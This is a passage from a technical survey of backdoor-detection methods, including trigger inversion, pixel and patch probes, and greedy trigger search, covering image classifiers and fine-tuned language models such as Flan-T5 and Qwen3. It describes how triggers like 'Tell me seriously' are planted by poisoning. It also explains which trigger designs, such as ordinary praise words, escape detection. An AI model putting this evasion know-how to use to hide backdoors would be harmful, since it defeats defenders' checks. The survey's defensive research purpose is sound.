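In a separate experiment with opaque 3 × 3 triggers on CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 94.5% of the time, while TrojanNN, Reflection Backdoor, Latent Backdoor and Input-Model Co-optimization all reached 100%. Only Reflection Backdoor succeeded much less often with a one-pixel trigger, probably because a single pixel can hardly look like a reflection. Pang and colleagues compare the single pixels with larger triggers that were 80% transparent, which makes the single pixels seem even more effective, since a 3 × 3 BadNets trigger worked only 72.4% of the time at that transparency.

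They conclude that backdoored networks, unlike clean ones, often have a single-pixel change that works on many images. The claim about backdoored networks follows directly from the success rates, but the contrast with clean networks is more of an inference because the experiment measured only backdoored ones.

Changing a single pixel can change a clean network's prediction, but typically for only one image at a time. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) describes an earlier attack that changed the label of 67.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 16.04% of ImageNet images by altering one pixel. The attack searched for a new pixel for every image and counted any wrong label as a success. Both conditions are much looser than those a trigger has to meet.

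A single change can make even a clean network misclassify many images if it can alter every pixel. *Cassandra* (2020) computed such changes for networks from an early TrojAI round and trained a detector to identify the backdoored networks from them. Using these changes alone, the detector was right 77.5% of the time, so the changes differ between clean and backdoored networks, but not reliably. A change that works on many images while altering only one pixel would be stronger evidence of a backdoor.

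### Pasting part of a suspect image into clean images

An attacker needs the trigger to work on real images, so a defender can test for it on those instead of on blank backgrounds. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* copies part of a suspect image into the same place in several clean images and checks whether they all get the suspect image's label. For example, suppose a black pixel in the lower right corner makes a digit classifier answer 0. If the defender copies that corner into pictures of a 3, a 5 and a 7, the classifier labels all three as 0. The same corner from a clean image would normally leave the labels unchanged.

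This is a form of input screening, since there has to be a suspect image to copy from. It needs only labels, not scores. The method computes five metrics, each a share between 0 and 1:

| Metric | What the defender does | Share that it records | Expected with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Pastes part of the suspect into clean images | Results that get the suspect's label | High |
| Weakness | The same | Results that keep the clean image's label | Low |
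| Sensitivity | Pastes part of each clean image into the suspect | Results that keep the suspect's label | High, if the trigger remains visible |
| Inverse sensitivity | The same | Results that get the clean image's label | Low, if the trigger remains visible |
| Noise invariance | Adds random noise to the suspect | Noisy copies that keep the suspect's label | Unusual at some noise levels |

Robustness corresponds to keeping a component and filling in the rest with a real image, while sensitivity corresponds to deleting a component. Robustness and weakness don't always add up to 1, because the classifier can give a pasted image a third label, and a clean image that already belongs to the suspect's class can count towards both.

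The method pastes a rectangle into the centre of the image, using 16 sizes from 10% to 90% of the image's height and width. It also uses 16 levels of noise, so each metric is a list of 16 numbers. With 30 clean images, this makes 480 images with the suspect's content pasted in, 480 with clean content pasted into the suspect, and 480 noisy copies. The total of 1,440 runs per suspect doesn't grow with the image's size, and it is well below the 19,110 pair probes for an image cut into 196 patches.

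To decide which values are abnormal, the method runs the same tests on the 30 clean images and trains one outlier detector per metric on the results. Each detector flags a suspect image if its values are much further from their neighbours than the clean values are from theirs. A sixth detector combines the outputs of the other five. Training requires no triggered images, and the defender uses a further 100 clean images to help set the threshold.

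The paper tested 15 combinations of attack and dataset, and the AUROC ranged from 0.924 to 0.992. It was higher than that of STRIP, which blends the suspect with other images, in 14 of the 15 cases. Three results bear directly on few-component probes:

- For a trigger consisting of one pixel in the centre of a digit, the AUROC was 0.989. The detector caught 92.6% of triggered images, with a false alarm rate of 1.05%.
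- For a trigger with one pixel in the centre and another in the upper left corner, it was 0.965. The detector caught 94.1%, with a false alarm rate of 1.35%.
- For the trigger made of two shapes, which works only when both are present, it was also 0.965.

The metrics complement each other. With sunglasses as the trigger on a face classifier, the AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.571 without the robustness metric. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.508 without noise invariance, so pasting regions alone was no better than guessing. Even with all five metrics, the chosen threshold gave a false alarm rate of 11.2% in this case, the highest of the 15 cases.

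Screening also reduces the share of images that are accepted and labelled correctly when there is no backdoor. On a clean digit classifier, this share was 95.86% with the detector and 98.95% without it.

### Blank backgrounds compared with real ones

A patch can give different results on a black background and on clean images. In an invented example, a road-sign classifier gives a black image a score of 0.30 for "speed limit". The defender takes three patches from images that the classifier labels "speed limit", tests each on a black background, and then pastes each into five clean signs of other classes.

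| Patch | "Speed limit" score on black | Clean signs relabelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| A corner with a white trigger square | 0.97 | 5 of 5 |
| A corner with plain sky | 0.75 | 0 of 5 |
| A large central patch with the number 50 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 |

The patch of sky scores 0.75 on a black background because the picture contains nothing else that could influence the classifier. When the patch is pasted onto a real sign, the sign determines the prediction, so pasting removes the false alarm that the blank background produced.

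The number 50 is a problem for both methods because it is real evidence for a speed limit, and because a large patch in the middle of another sign hides most of what made that sign recognisable. Differential analysis addresses this by comparing the suspect image with clean images at the same region size. If large central patches from clean images often make the classifier give other images their labels, a high score for this patch is not unusual.

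A blank background still has the advantage of needing no clean images, and it shows what a patch does on its own. Its unfamiliarity probably distorts the scores more on some datasets than on others. Handwritten digits already have a black background, so a black image with one bright pixel is not very strange for a digit classifier, while a road sign on pure black is much stranger for a road sign classifier.

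Huang, Peng and colleagues compared black, white and average-image backgrounds, but only on one clean and one backdoored digit network. Black and the average image both worked well, and they preferred black because it requires no data. These results are weak evidence about photographs, where it matters more to confirm the candidates on real images.

### Patch size and alignment

Patch probes, unlike single-pixel probes, depend on where the image is cut. If a trigger lies across the border between two patches, no single-patch probe contains all of it. A 4 × 4 trigger has 29 × 29 = 841 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image. The table shows how often a randomly placed trigger of this size fits entirely inside one patch, and how often it fits inside either one patch or a pair of patches.

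| Patch size | Patches | Inside one patch | Inside one patch or a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 8% | 48% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 48% | 90% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 | 80% | 99% |

Pairs of patches miss the trigger only when it covers a point where four patches meet. With patches the same size as the trigger, this happens more than half the time. Wang and colleagues' white square fits a 4 × 4 grid perfectly because it sits exactly in the bottom right corner, but a defender can't assume that other triggers will line up with the grid.

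Larger patches are more likely to contain the whole trigger, but they also contain more ordinary evidence. A 16 × 16 patch covers a quarter of the image and may well include enough of a sign to identify it. Overlapping patches are usually a better solution. If the defender moves an 8 × 8 patch across the image in steps of 4 pixels, every 4 × 4 trigger falls completely inside at least one patch. This takes 49 probes, compared with 64 single probes for the smallest patches in the table.

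No grid helps much if the attacker scatters the trigger, because each patch may then contain no more than one or two of its pixels. The defender has to rely on part of the trigger being enough to activate the backdoor. Pang and colleagues compared square triggers of nine pixels with triggers of nine randomly placed pixels. Scattering the pixels raised the success rate of BadNets from 72.4% to 97.6%, though it slightly weakened the two attacks that had already reached 100%.

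Testing in both directions can help when the copied regions don't line up with the trigger. One trigger in the *Differential Analysis* experiments has a pixel in each corner of the image. The largest central region covers 90% of the height and width, so copying it into a clean image leaves out the trigger pixels. The AUROC was still 0.953, probably because of the reverse test, in which pasting a clean centre into the suspect image leaves those pixels in place and the attacker's label unchanged. Adding regions anchored in the lower right corner raised the AUROC to 0.973 for this trigger but made little difference overall.

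### Cutting images along visible boundaries

Another way to improve alignment is to follow the shapes in the image. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces TRIM, which uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions such as objects, parts and textures. TRIM removes one region at a time and fills the hole with plausible content, extending the neighbouring pixels in small images and using an image generator in large ones. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as part of a possible trigger. It then removes all such regions together and classifies the repaired image.

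This deletion test avoids blank backgrounds and requires only labels. On CIFAR-10 with 3 × 3 triggers, it reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.94% to 3.77%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%, a substantial loss for users who are not under attack. With 7 × 7 triggers, the three attacks tested succeeded only 1.07% of the time on average. The larger trigger was no harder to remove, perhaps because it forms a clearer region.

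Region size still matters. TRIM ignores regions above a certain share of the image, because removing the main object would change the label of a clean picture too. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied this limit and measured how often attacks still worked after the repair:

| Largest region tested | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the image | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
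| 30% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| No limit | 8.5% | 10.6% |

A low limit excludes some regions that contain triggers, but raising it lets TRIM alter more of the ordinary picture. Visible damage to clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 2.3% to 5% over the same range. All the other tests used a limit of 25%.

Like other tests that delete one component at a time, TRIM can miss triggers that substitute for each other, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge. In their test with two separate triggers, however, it cut attack success from 91.56% to 3.45%. It did worst against triggers that vary from image to image, which still worked 16.34% of the time.

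Filling holes realistically can also be slow. The image generator takes about 5.87 seconds per replacement, compared with 0.02 seconds for filling the hole from neighbouring pixels. TRIM saves time by storing regions it has already checked. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, only about 10% of new regions needed filling.

### How the older results stand

TRIM's success supports the idea of testing small parts of an image. It doesn't update the older figures, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compare TRIM with other defences. Nobody appears to have retested the one-pixel signature or differential analysis in 2025 or 2026. The papers on these two methods used convolutional networks, so it is unclear how well either would work on vision transformers, where Cognitive Distillation ranked clean and poisoned images in the wrong order.

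The signature may also be less accurate on much larger models. Reese and colleagues found that detectors based on a network's weights worked best on small models with a reference set available, and were much less effective on large, complex architectures. The signature is computed from outputs instead of weights, but it needs the same kind of reference set, and most of the networks it was tested on were tiny by current standards. The pasting method needs no reference networks, so it is easier to try on a new architecture, but a defender would still have to check its false alarm rate on clean images first.

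## How are such probes used on text classifiers?

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, so a defender can test every token in it. Flan-T5-small, the film-review classifier from the earlier example, has about 30,000 tokens, whereas a colour pixel has millions of possible values. A word also needs no black background, because it is already a very short text. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* (2022), Kurita and colleagues proposed an exhaustive test in 2020. Their test adds each word in the vocabulary to clean texts and measures how often the label changes. This can find a one-word trigger, but there are far too many pairs of words to test them all this way.

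The drawback is that words like "magnificent" have a strong effect even without a backdoor. When Li and colleagues compared a backdoored version of Flan-T5-small with a clean one, the most influential words in both were mostly ordinary praise and criticism.

### Scoring a word alone and in other texts

A defender can show the classifier a word alone and record the class scores, like showing an image classifier a patch on a black background. The defender can also add the word to clean texts from other classes and record how far their scores move, like pasting a patch into clean images. In a sentiment classifier, "magnificent" should score high for the positive class alone but may barely change the score of a long, scathing review, whereas an attacker needs a trigger that works even on that review.

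Li and colleagues applied both tests to their backdoored classifier, which has the trigger "Tell me seriously." and the target class "positive". In the first test, "seriously" scored at least 0.98 but ranked only 521st.

To score a word added to other texts, they used the margin:

M_t(z) = average of [p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z)] over clean texts x from classes other than t

Here z is the candidate word or phrase, t is the suspected target class, and s is the correct class of the text x. The prompt also contains an instruction, such as a question about the review's sentiment. The margin M is close to 1 if the classifier remains confident in the correct class, and it falls towards −1 as the candidate shifts the predictions to the target class. If the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" add up to 1, the average probability of the target class is (1 − M)/2. The last column of the table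 uses this formula.

| Classifier | Suspected target | Token | Rank | Margin | Average target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Positive | Effective | 1 | 0.241 | 38% |
| Backdoored | Positive | infectious | 7 | 0.437 | 28% |
| Backdoored | Positive | seriously | 830 | 0.798 | 10% |
| Backdoored | Negative | bland | 1 | 0.064 | 47% |
| Clean | Positive | loves | 1 | 0.306 | 35% |
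| Clean | Negative | awful | 1 | 0.084 | 46% |

"Seriously" gets 98% alone but only about 10% in a negative review, where hundreds of other words favour "negative". A scan that kept the top few hundred tokens would miss it on either test. The strongest single token in the backdoored classifier also favours "negative", so a defender who relied on the largest effect would identify the wrong target class. The clean classifier gives similar results.

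The full phrase has a margin of −0.988, or a target probability of about 99%. Most of its effect therefore seems to come from the words acting together, as in a pair with a large pair effect. However, Li and colleagues found that it ranked only 1,892nd among three-token phrases, because three strongly positive words can have the same effect. In the clean classifier, for example, "infectious thoroughly incontournable" reached −0.997 (the vocabulary includes French, German and Romanian words). *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* reports the same problem and limits its search to one or two words, since longer candidates often change the label by changing the text's meaning.

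### Discounting words typical of the class

Li and colleagues' method, CSO-LLM, adds a penalty for candidates that work in the same way as ordinary evidence. (CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization.) Let φ(x) be the activations of one internal layer for the text x, taken at the last token. Adding the candidate z changes them to φ(x, z). The penalty compares this change with the difference between x and a clean text x′ from the target class:

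C_t(z) = average cosine between [φ(x, z) − φ(x)] and [φ(x′) − φ(x)]

The cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. "Magnificent" should move a negative review's activations towards those of positive reviews, so it gets a high penalty. A trigger can change the label without moving the activations in that direction. For the full trigger phrase, the most common cosine values were slightly negative.

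The combined score is J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · C_t(z), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A low score is suspicious. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and falls from 1st place to 2,354th. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises from 830th to 2nd.

The penalty dominates this ranking. The margin can vary by at most 2, so with λ = 50, a difference of more than 0.04 in the average cosine outweighs any difference in margin. The published ranks don't quite match the published scores; for example, "MUST" has a lower combined score than "infectious" but a worse rank. Some of the figures may be misprints, although "seriously" has by far the lowest score of the 11 tokens listed.

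Computing the penalty requires activations, so a defender who sees only class scores cannot use it. To choose the layer and λ, Li and colleagues fine-tune some copies of the suspect model on clean data and plant a known trigger, "nb cf", in others. They then pick the settings that best separate the two groups. Using copies means they do not need a separate collection of clean models.

### Blacklists that delete the trigger

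A simpler way to deal with words like "magnificent" is to score every token alone with the classifier and exclude the high-scoring ones from the search. In the backdoored Flan-T5-small, this would probably remove "seriously" too. A cutoff at the top 600 tokens would remove it and a cutoff at the top 500 would not, but the defender has no way of knowing which to use.

An earlier method from the same group, BABI, did use a blacklist. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, took the scores from Flan-T5-small before fine-tuning, when it had not yet learned the backdoor. They excluded tokens with a score above 0.80 for "positive" or 0.65 for "negative". The number of excluded tokens depends heavily on the threshold:

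| Threshold | Excluded as positive | Excluded as negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,789 | 727 |
| 0.80 | 3,088 | 1,083 |
| 0.75 | 4,688 | 1,547 |
| 0.70 | 7,038 | 2,182 |
| 0.65 | 10,148 | 3,028 |

At 0.65, the positive list would cover about a third of the vocabulary. Even so, a blacklist can miss words typical of the class, and the one in this experiment missed some positive foreign words. BABI therefore also had a penalty, simpler than CSO-LLM's, that compared the activations for the candidate alone with those for clean texts of the target class.

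Li and colleagues tested BABI on five clean and five backdoored versions of Flan-T5-small, fine-tuned on short film reviews. The trigger, "Seriously", was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. When the detection scores were plotted, the backdoored models with the correct target class were separate from all other cases. This was promising, but the test covered only ten models and one trigger, and Li and colleagues drew the boundary between the two groups after seeing the results.

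*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the vocabulary by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. The method is for models that generate text. It gives both models the same neutral starting token and keeps the next tokens whose probabilities are most elevated in the suspect model compared with the clean one. Ordinary associations should largely cancel out, because both models have them. However, someone with a clean model for the task could just use that model, an objection Li and colleagues raise about several other detectors.

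### Growing phrases from single tokens

BABI and CSO-LLM use almost the same procedure to get from single tokens to phrases:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary and keep the best 20.
2. Combine each of these with every other token, trying the different orders, and keep the best 20 pairs.
3. Extend the pairs to three tokens in the same way.
4. Repeat the search for every class that could be the target.

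BABI stops at three tokens, while CSO-LLM stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. With 30,000 candidate tokens, the greedy search tests about 1.2 million pairs per class instead of 900 million. On the BABI models, the search recovered "Tell me seriously", ranking it first in one case and second in another. "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" also ranked near the top, so the backdoor may respond to close variants of the phrase.

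The search depends on part of the trigger standing out early. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) gives an example from TrojAI where no part does, the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it had a high success rate, but "discern", "belief" and "commentator" worked when combined. A greedy search would probably discard "discern" in the first round and never reach the combination. A scan of all pairs would also miss this trigger.

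Greedy search is also slow. CSO-LLM took 1,400 minutes on one graphics processor for Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version, which optimises the vectors that represent tokens inside the model instead of trying actual tokens, took 20 minutes but does not recover the trigger's words.

### Detection results across models

Li and colleagues tested CSO-LLM on four language models, each fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into seven topics. The triggers were the phrase "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". The researchers planted each trigger in two ways, by relabelling the poisoned texts and by adding the trigger only to texts that already belonged to the target class.

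For each method, the table shows how many of the 40 backdoored models it detected, then how many of the 10 clean models it flagged. These results are for the higher poisoning rates. A detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target class.

| Classifier | Task | CSO-LLM | PICCOLO | Margin without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | Reviews | 39 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
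| Flan-T5-large | Reviews | 37 / 2 | 27 / 6 | 3 / 8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reviews | 39 / 1 | 37 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reviews | 37 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 5 / 10 |
| Flan-T5-small | Topics | 38 / 0 | 19 / 2 | 0 / 10 |
| Flan-T5-large | Topics | 37 / 1 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Topics | 40 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | Topics | 38 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 10 |

In total, CSO-LLM found 305 of 320 backdoored models (95%) and flagged 5 of 80 clean ones (6%). Without the penalty, the same search found only 8 backdoored models and flagged 76 clean ones, so searching only for phrases that change the label did not work as a detector on these tasks. The faster version of CSO-LLM found 281 backdoored models and flagged 10 clean ones. Li and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates on four of the eight combinations, where the slower version found 143 of 160 backdoored models.

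CSO-LLM also recovered most of the trigger words. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", the best candidates contained 238 of 240 trigger tokens when the attacker had relabelled texts, and 213 of 240 when the labels were correct. The comparison with other methods on this measure is less reliable because the search without the penalty has identical figures for three combinations of model and task, possibly due to a copying error.

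The main limitation is that all these results come from two short triggers. Ten clean models per combination are also too few to tell whether the false alarm rate varies between tasks. PICCOLO was at a disadvantage with "mb" because the trigger was not in its word list, but that doesn't explain its poor results on "Tell me seriously" in the topic task.

### Triggers made of ordinary praise

CSO-LLM penalizes words typical of the target class, so an attacker could use such words as the trigger. Li and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, with ten models for each of two triggers. The search over actual tokens detected "magnificent" in all ten models. Neither version of CSO-LLM detected "fabulous magnificent" in any of them, even though the attack always worked and average clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

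They argue that this attack loses much of its secrecy. In the "fabulous magnificent" models, other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", also changed negative reviews to positive. Across 20 such words, the median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger. ONION, a screening method that removes words that make a text read less naturally, also removed both trigger words from the poisoned inputs, but lowered clean accuracy by 4%. It does not remove "Tell me seriously", so the two approaches could complement each other. A buyer who measured only accuracy on clean reviews would probably still not notice a problem.

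### Finding part of a trigger

Older detectors show that a defender can often recognise a backdoor from one word of its trigger. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to write probe texts instead of scanning the vocabulary. This network learns to alter random strings of words so that the suspect classifier changes its answer. A diversity term in the training objective makes the network more likely to add the same few words to many different strings. T-Miner keeps the additions that change the classifier's answer on at least 60% of a test set, then checks whether any of them produce unusual activations compared with random phrases from the target class. It needs only the model and its vocabulary, not real texts.

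Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models across five tasks, including restaurant reviews, hate speech and news topics. T-Miner identified every backdoored model but also wrongly flagged three clean ones. The reported accuracy is 98.75%, which matches the share of clean models that T-Miner classified correctly. Accuracy across all the models was 99.4% (477 of 480).

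T-Miner found at least one trigger word in every backdoored model. Of the 60 models with four-word triggers, it found one word in 41, two in 17, three in 2 and all four in none. It could still detect these models because its generator combined trigger words with ordinary ones. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it found only "stuffed", but adding "goto stuffed wonderful" changed the classification of 98% of the test strings. The search in *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* similarly found "unwatchable weekend" for a trigger sentence that ended in "last weekend". But it detected only three of nine models with sentence triggers, because those classifiers depended less on individual words.

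The false alarms also came from ordinary words. All three clean models that T-Miner flagged were restaurant-review classifiers, with candidates such as "delicious gem phenomenal". "Delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive reviews, so the classifier had learned a natural shortcut that worked much like a trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* had a similar problem with tweets. Two offensive words could make a clean classifier label almost any tweet "offensive", while the best words in the opposite direction worked only 40% of the time. The detector compares classes, so it flagged this imbalance as a backdoor. The paper's reported precision and recall imply three false alarms on 11 clean models.

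T-Miner did much worse on larger models. When Liu and colleagues ran it on a sample of TrojAI models based on the transformers DistilBERT and GPT, it found 9 of 100 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 clean ones. In one example, it added different words to different strings, and none of them worked reliably as a trigger.

PICCOLO, their own method, uses gradient-based trigger inversion to produce a shortlist of likely trigger words. It then tests the words singly and in pairs on up to 20 clean sentences per class, and flags the model if any word or pair has a success rate above 90%. If none does, it measures whether the classifier pays special attention to one of the words, which Liu and colleagues call word discriminativity analysis:

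1. Insert the word into half of a set of sentences. Train a linear classifier to tell from the model's activations which sentences contain it. The weights of this classifier, θ, show which activations record the word's presence.
2. Vary each activation separately and measure how much the score for the suspected target class changes. This gives a list of importance values, I.
3. Multiply the matching entries of θ and I and add up the results. A total above 170 means that the activations that record the word also strongly affect the class, so PICCOLO flags the model.

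For the seven-word trigger that begins with "discern", the word "belief" scored 193, compared with a maximum of 119 in a clean model. PICCOLO could therefore flag the model without finding a phrase that activated the backdoor.

On the test models from the same TrojAI round, PICCOLO detected 213 of 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 18 of 240 clean ones, an accuracy of about 91%. Without the discriminativity analysis, accuracy fell to 77%. This is probably the closest available estimate of how well one- and two-word probes work on transformers when the defender already has a good shortlist.

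PICCOLO's results also depend on its word list, which normally contains 7,000 common words. When Liu and colleagues chose triggers from the next 7,000, the detection rate was 58%. Expanding the list to 21,000 words raised it to 85%. CSO-LLM also restricts its search. For the Qwen3 models, it searches about 58,000 English tokens out of more than 150,000, on the assumption that a foreign word would look out of place in an English text.

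### Scanning the vocabulary of an image generator

*TokenScanner* (September 2026) suggests that scanning single tokens can be fast and accurate on models other than classifiers. It inspects LoRAs, small sets of add-on weights that people download to customise text-to-image models. The method places every token in the vocabulary into four short phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the add-on weights respond. It generates no images, so a scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds.

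In a test on 840 backdoored and 840 clean LoRAs, the method detected 96.55% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. Its top five candidates included a trigger token in 99.40% of cases, though for triggers of several tokens, finding any one of them counted. Without the short phrases used as context, the detection rate fell to 58.57%, but a single phrase raised it to 95%.

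These figures don't carry over directly to text classifiers, because the method examines a LoRA's add-on weights instead of class scores. Those weights are separate from the base model, so the scan can ignore most of what the base model already associates with a word. Someone inspecting a complete classifier can't separate the changes this way without the original model.

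## How can the search reach triggers with more than two components?

Testing every pair of pixels in a 32 × 32 image takes under a minute at 10,000 probes per second. Testing every set of three takes about five hours, and every set of four about 53 days. To find larger triggers, a defender has to use each result to choose what to test next. A defender who has a suspect input can start with the whole input and remove pieces. Without one, the defender can use the model's gradients to adjust many components at once.

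### Halving a suspect input

Suppose a classifier calls a scathing film review positive, and the defender suspects a trigger. The whole review is enough to produce the target class, so some smallest part of it must be too. Cutting the review in two and keeping whichever half still comes out positive works only if the entire trigger lies in one half. The following version also works when the trigger is spread out:

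1. Keep the first half of the components and replace the rest with the fill value. If the target class persists, discard the second half. If it disappears, the second half contains something the trigger needs, so restore half of it and test again.
2. Keep halving the uncertain stretch until one component is left. This is the last component of the trigger.
3. Keep that component in every later test, discard everything after it, and search the components before it in the same way.
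4. Stop when the components found so far produce the target class by themselves.

In the invented 16-word review "The plot drags, lantern jokes fall flat, walnut nobody laughs, and the ending copper feels endless", the trigger consists of "lantern", "walnut" and "copper" (words 4, 8 and 14) and works only when all three are present.

| Test | Words kept | Class | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Negative | The last trigger word is among 9–16 |
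| 2 | 1–12 | Negative | It is among 13–16 |
| 3 | 1–14 | Positive | It is 13 or 14 |
| 4 | 1–13 | Negative | It is 14, "copper" |
| 5 | 14 | Negative | "Copper" needs other words |
| 6 | 1–7 and 14 | Negative | The next trigger word is among 8–13 |
| 7 | 1–10 and 14 | Positive | It is among 8–10 |
| 8 | 1–9 and 14 | Positive | It is 8 or 9 |
| 9 | 1–8 and 14 | Positive | It is 8, "walnut" |
| 10 | 8 and 14 | Negative | There is at least one more |
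| 11 | 1–4, 8 and 14 | Positive | It is among 1–4 |
| 12 | 1–2, 8 and 14 | Negative | It is 3 or 4 |
| 13 | 1–3, 8 and 14 | Negative | It is 4, "lantern" |
| 14 | 4, 8 and 14 | Positive | The trigger is complete |

The search takes 14 tests, whereas testing every set of three among 16 words could take 560. In general, finding one trigger component among n takes about log₂ n tests, because each test halves the number of candidates. A trigger with k components therefore takes about k log₂ n tests, plus one check after each component. For nine pixels scattered over a 1,024-pixel image, that is about 99 tests, compared with more than 10²¹ possible sets of nine. The defender needs only the classifier's labels, not its scores.

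The method assumes that restoring components never makes the target class disappear, but real classifiers can violate this assumption. In Li and colleagues' backdoored review classifier, "seriously" looked strongly positive by itself but had little effect in negative reviews. With a word like that, the classifier may label a short stretch of text positive and a longer one negative, so the search can discard the wrong half. Repeating the search with the words removed in a different order takes little compute and helps check the result, because a real trigger should turn up each time.

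Halving also returns an answer for inputs that carry no trigger. For example, it might extract "magnificent" from a positive review. If the fill produces the target class, the search can discard the whole trigger because the classifier still outputs that class without it. As with pair probes, the defender needs a fill that favours another class and has to confirm the result on clean inputs. If the input contains two copies of the trigger, one run finds only one of them.

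Halving no longer saves tests when the trigger is large. The reduced triggers in the Cognitive Distillation experiments had roughly 410 pixels left. If a backdoor needed all of them, halving would take more than 4,100 tests, while removing one pixel at a time would take 1,024.

### Turning the choice of components into a mask

Without a suspect input, the defender has nothing to halve and has to find both the positions and the content of the trigger's components. Trigger inversion does this by replacing the yes-or-no choice of components with the mask m from the stamping formula, which can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Tiny changes in the mask then cause tiny changes in the scores, so the defender can calculate a gradient, which shows how a change at each pixel would affect the result, for all pixels at once.

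Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, searches for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

average of L(c, f(x′)) + λ · size(m)

Here x′ is a clean image stamped with the pattern, and the average runs over a set of such images. The first term, L, is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives class c. It is 2.3 when that probability is 10% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The second term penalises large patterns. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the classifier still assigns more than 99% of the stamped images to class c.

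This is close to a few-component probe that uses real images as the fill. The mask marks which components to keep, and each clean image is used in turn as the background. If a small mask has a low loss, the few components it keeps are sufficient on nearly all of those backgrounds.

Text needs a different relaxation because there is nothing halfway between two words. Growing phrases from the best single tokens avoids this problem by testing only real tokens. DBS, a method that Reese and colleagues describe, instead gives every token in the vocabulary a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and feeds the classifier the weighted mixture. DBS gradually forces the weight onto a single token. Forcing it too early tends to trap the search on a token that has little effect.

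### Finding the class with an unusually small mask

Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class. For the backdoor's target class, the mask never needs to be larger than the planted trigger. For other classes, the pattern has to outweigh the ordinary evidence in every image, so it should need to be much larger.

An outlier test then compares the mask sizes. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 73.5, and the median distance from it is 7.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 11.1. The smallest mask is 61.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 61.5 / 11.1 = 5.5. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is below the median size and has an index above 2. If the test used the mean and standard deviation instead, the same mask would score only 2.7, because one extreme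 value inflates the standard deviation.

In the 2019 experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the test flagged 23 harmless classes along with the real target. The table compares the planted triggers with the ones the search recovered.

| Model | Planted size | Recovered size |
|---|---|---|
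| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German road signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square designed to excite chosen neurons | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark designed to excite chosen neurons | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The recovered triggers were smaller than the originals but worked slightly better, making the models classify at least 97.5% of images as the target class. They appeared in the same place as the planted squares in the first four models, but in the last two they appeared elsewhere and looked different. A defender can therefore find a working trigger without finding the one the attacker planted.

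Wang and colleagues also reduced the search time for models with many classes. After about ten rounds of optimisation, the ranking of the classes by mask size had mostly settled, so they finished the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. This cut the time for the 1,283-class model by three quarters, to 1.3 hours.

The outlier test stops working when the target class no longer stands out. On road signs, it failed once the white-square trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, although the search still recovered the triggers. When nine triggers shared a target class, one run of the search found only one of them. It took three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the model to ignore it to bring the success rate of each of the nine below 5%. For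 a class-conditional trigger, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, or 1,806 pairs for 43 classes.

### Small patterns that nobody planted

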